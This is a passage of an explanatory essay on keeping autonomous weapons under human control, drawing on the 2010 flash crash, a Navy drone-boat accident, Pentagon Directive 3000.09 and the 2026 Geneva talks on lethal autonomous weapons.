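Hehir (2026) argues in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the faster automated systems work together, the harder it is for people to notice and correct errors. Scharre makes a similar argument about runs of errors, and writers on autonomous weapons often illustrate it with the American stock-market crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies lost nearly a tenth of its value within minutes.

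American regulators published a detailed reconstruction that September. An investment firm had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the stock market, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This increased trading volume, so the first program sold faster, which pushed the price down further. The programs together caused the crash, even though each could have been following its instructions correctly.

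At 2:45 p.m., before any person had stopped the fall, the futures exchange's software detected that further sales would push the price down too far and paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes because no similar pause applied to them, and a few sold for a cent. Regulators then introduced automatic halts for individual shares whose prices moved too quickly.

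In 2010, the machines' errors happened too fast for people to stop, but another machine with a simple rule was fast enough. Defense One proposes something similar for weapons, "human circuit breakers" that stop a system when it begins to fail. A person may be too slow for this if the system fires every few seconds. It would be better for such a system to halt automatically and leave the next decision to a person.

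A halt is harder to design for a missile battery than for a market. The exchanges could cancel more than 20,000 of the worst trades afterwards, but nobody can undo an interceptor's hit on an aircraft. A market can also close for five seconds without much harm, while a battery that stops firing during an attack may be destroyed.

The hypothetical battery described earlier fires six wrong shots before its crew understand the problem. An automatic halt after two shots would save four friendly aircraft each time the software fails. If it fails in one engagement in 1,000, the halt saves an average of 0.004 aircraft per engagement. But the halt might also stop the battery by mistake during a real attack. If each mistaken halt lets one missile through, and that is as bad as losing a friendly aircraft, the halt is worth having only if mistaken halts happen in fewer than one engagement in 250.

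A burst of firing is a poor trigger for a halt, since a real attack by many missiles would also cause a burst. Disagreement between two radars, or a friendly IFF reply from an object the battery has just fired at, would be more informative. But an enemy who learned the rule might be able to set off the halt.

### The drone boat that capsized its tow

Hehir recounts a US Navy test in which an uncrewed boat capsized a tugboat after only three minutes outside human control, and the Coast Guard rescued the tug's captain. Reuters had described what appears to be the same accident in an August 2025 report. A drone boat under tow off California suddenly accelerated, capsizing the support boat towing it and throwing that boat's captain into the water.

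Reuters attributed this and another recent accident to a combination of software failures and human error. A person familiar with the tests told the agency that communication had failed between the boats' onboard systems and software from outside suppliers. The Navy does not seem to have published an inquiry, so it is unclear which fault came first.

Three minutes is much longer than the ten seconds a ship's crew may have against a supersonic missile. People on the scene probably realized quickly that something was wrong, but they had no way to stop the boat before it did harm. A switch that physically disconnected the engine during towing might have prevented the accident whatever the software did. Defense One notes that operators of the Patriot systems in 2003 could reach the equipment and turn it off after the shootdowns. A remote "kill switch", by contrast, works only if the radio link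 is working and the software still responds to it.

A drone out of radio contact needs limits that work without a message from its operator. It could, for example, switch off its warhead when it leaves a set area, when a timer runs out, or when its estimate of its position becomes too uncertain. These limits might not have saved the people at Zaporizhzhia, because the drone was close to its intended target and could still have been within its time limit.

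### What the Pentagon requires before fielding

Directive 3000.09 requires developers to test autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get further instructions from an operator. A drone with no radio link can't get those instructions, so it would have to stop. The weapon's controls must also show trained operators the system's status and how to turn its functions on and off.

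Senior Pentagon officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Automatic defences that people supervise are exempt from this review if they protect crewed ships or occupied bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks and shoot at objects, such as missiles, rather than people. They still have to meet the testing requirements. The crews of these exempt systems have the least time to decide, but these are also the systems for which limits on area and target type work best.

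The original 2012 directive prohibited a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft from choosing new targets if it lost contact with its operator. A Ukrainian drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has marked would satisfy this rule. The Zaporizhzhia drone's operator had selected only the petrol station as a whole, so whether the drone would have complied depends on how broadly one reads "target".

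The Pentagon said its 2023 revision left the core of the directive unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The next revision may change more. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, the White House ordered an update by 3 September 2026 to account for rapid advances in AI and ensure the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. No new version appeared to be public by late November.

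Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth about the danger of a hasty revision and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing, fielded weapons faster or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. The targeting doctrine of April 2026 may worry him because it suggests that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", as NDTV reported. But a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Aegis and Patriot can do both in automatic mode, so the official's statement can be true only if it did not count their older software as AI.

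Written requirements also protect people only if developers follow them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (which investigated Dhahran under an earlier name) reported on ten of more than 300 Pentagon AI projects. Officials on four of the ten said their requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten positions. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the guidelines come from a 2021 memo separate from Directive 3000.09, so these findings don't show how often developers break the directive.

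### Two years to draft an instrument in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 agreement with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member countries met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 and gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) and the outlet's report on the closing night. In September the group had agreed on elements of a possible text, but not on its legal force.

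About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal treaty negotiations, Khaama Press reports. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference chose "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

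Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that users can't predict exactly what the weapons will hit, that it may be unclear who is responsible for a wrongful death, and that armies are already using the technology while talks continue. The UN human rights office also fears that criminals and armed groups will get weapons that target people. According to Anews, the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

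Reports of the conference gave less attention to the opponents' case. Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons* describes countries with the technology as reluctant to accept restrictions, but they have also made legal and safety arguments. Russia has long maintained that existing humanitarian law is enough. In earlier talks the United States argued, much as Heller does, that autonomous functions could make attacks more accurate and spare civilians. At the previous review conference in 2021, the United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct, which got little support, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021).

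Existing law forbids attacks on civilians, but it sets no specific limit on how large an area an autonomous weapon may search or for how long. A new treaty could set these limits, which matter most when nobody can approve each shot. A ban only on weapons that target people would not clearly have covered the Zaporizhzhia drone, because its software was searching for propane tanks.

Any such treaty would be hard to enforce. Hindustan Times points out that a drone with last-mile autonomy and one that chooses its own target can have the same body, camera and computer. They differ in their software and in whether a person picked the target, and inspectors may be able to tell them apart only from wreckage after an attack. Investigators at Zaporizhzhia could read the code because nobody had encrypted it, but the next army to use such a drone could easily encrypt it.

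The convention works by consensus, so one country can block the result in 2028. Some observers and former officers want states to consider negotiating elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines negotiated elsewhere in the 1990s and had a treaty by 1997, but neither Russia nor the United States has joined it.
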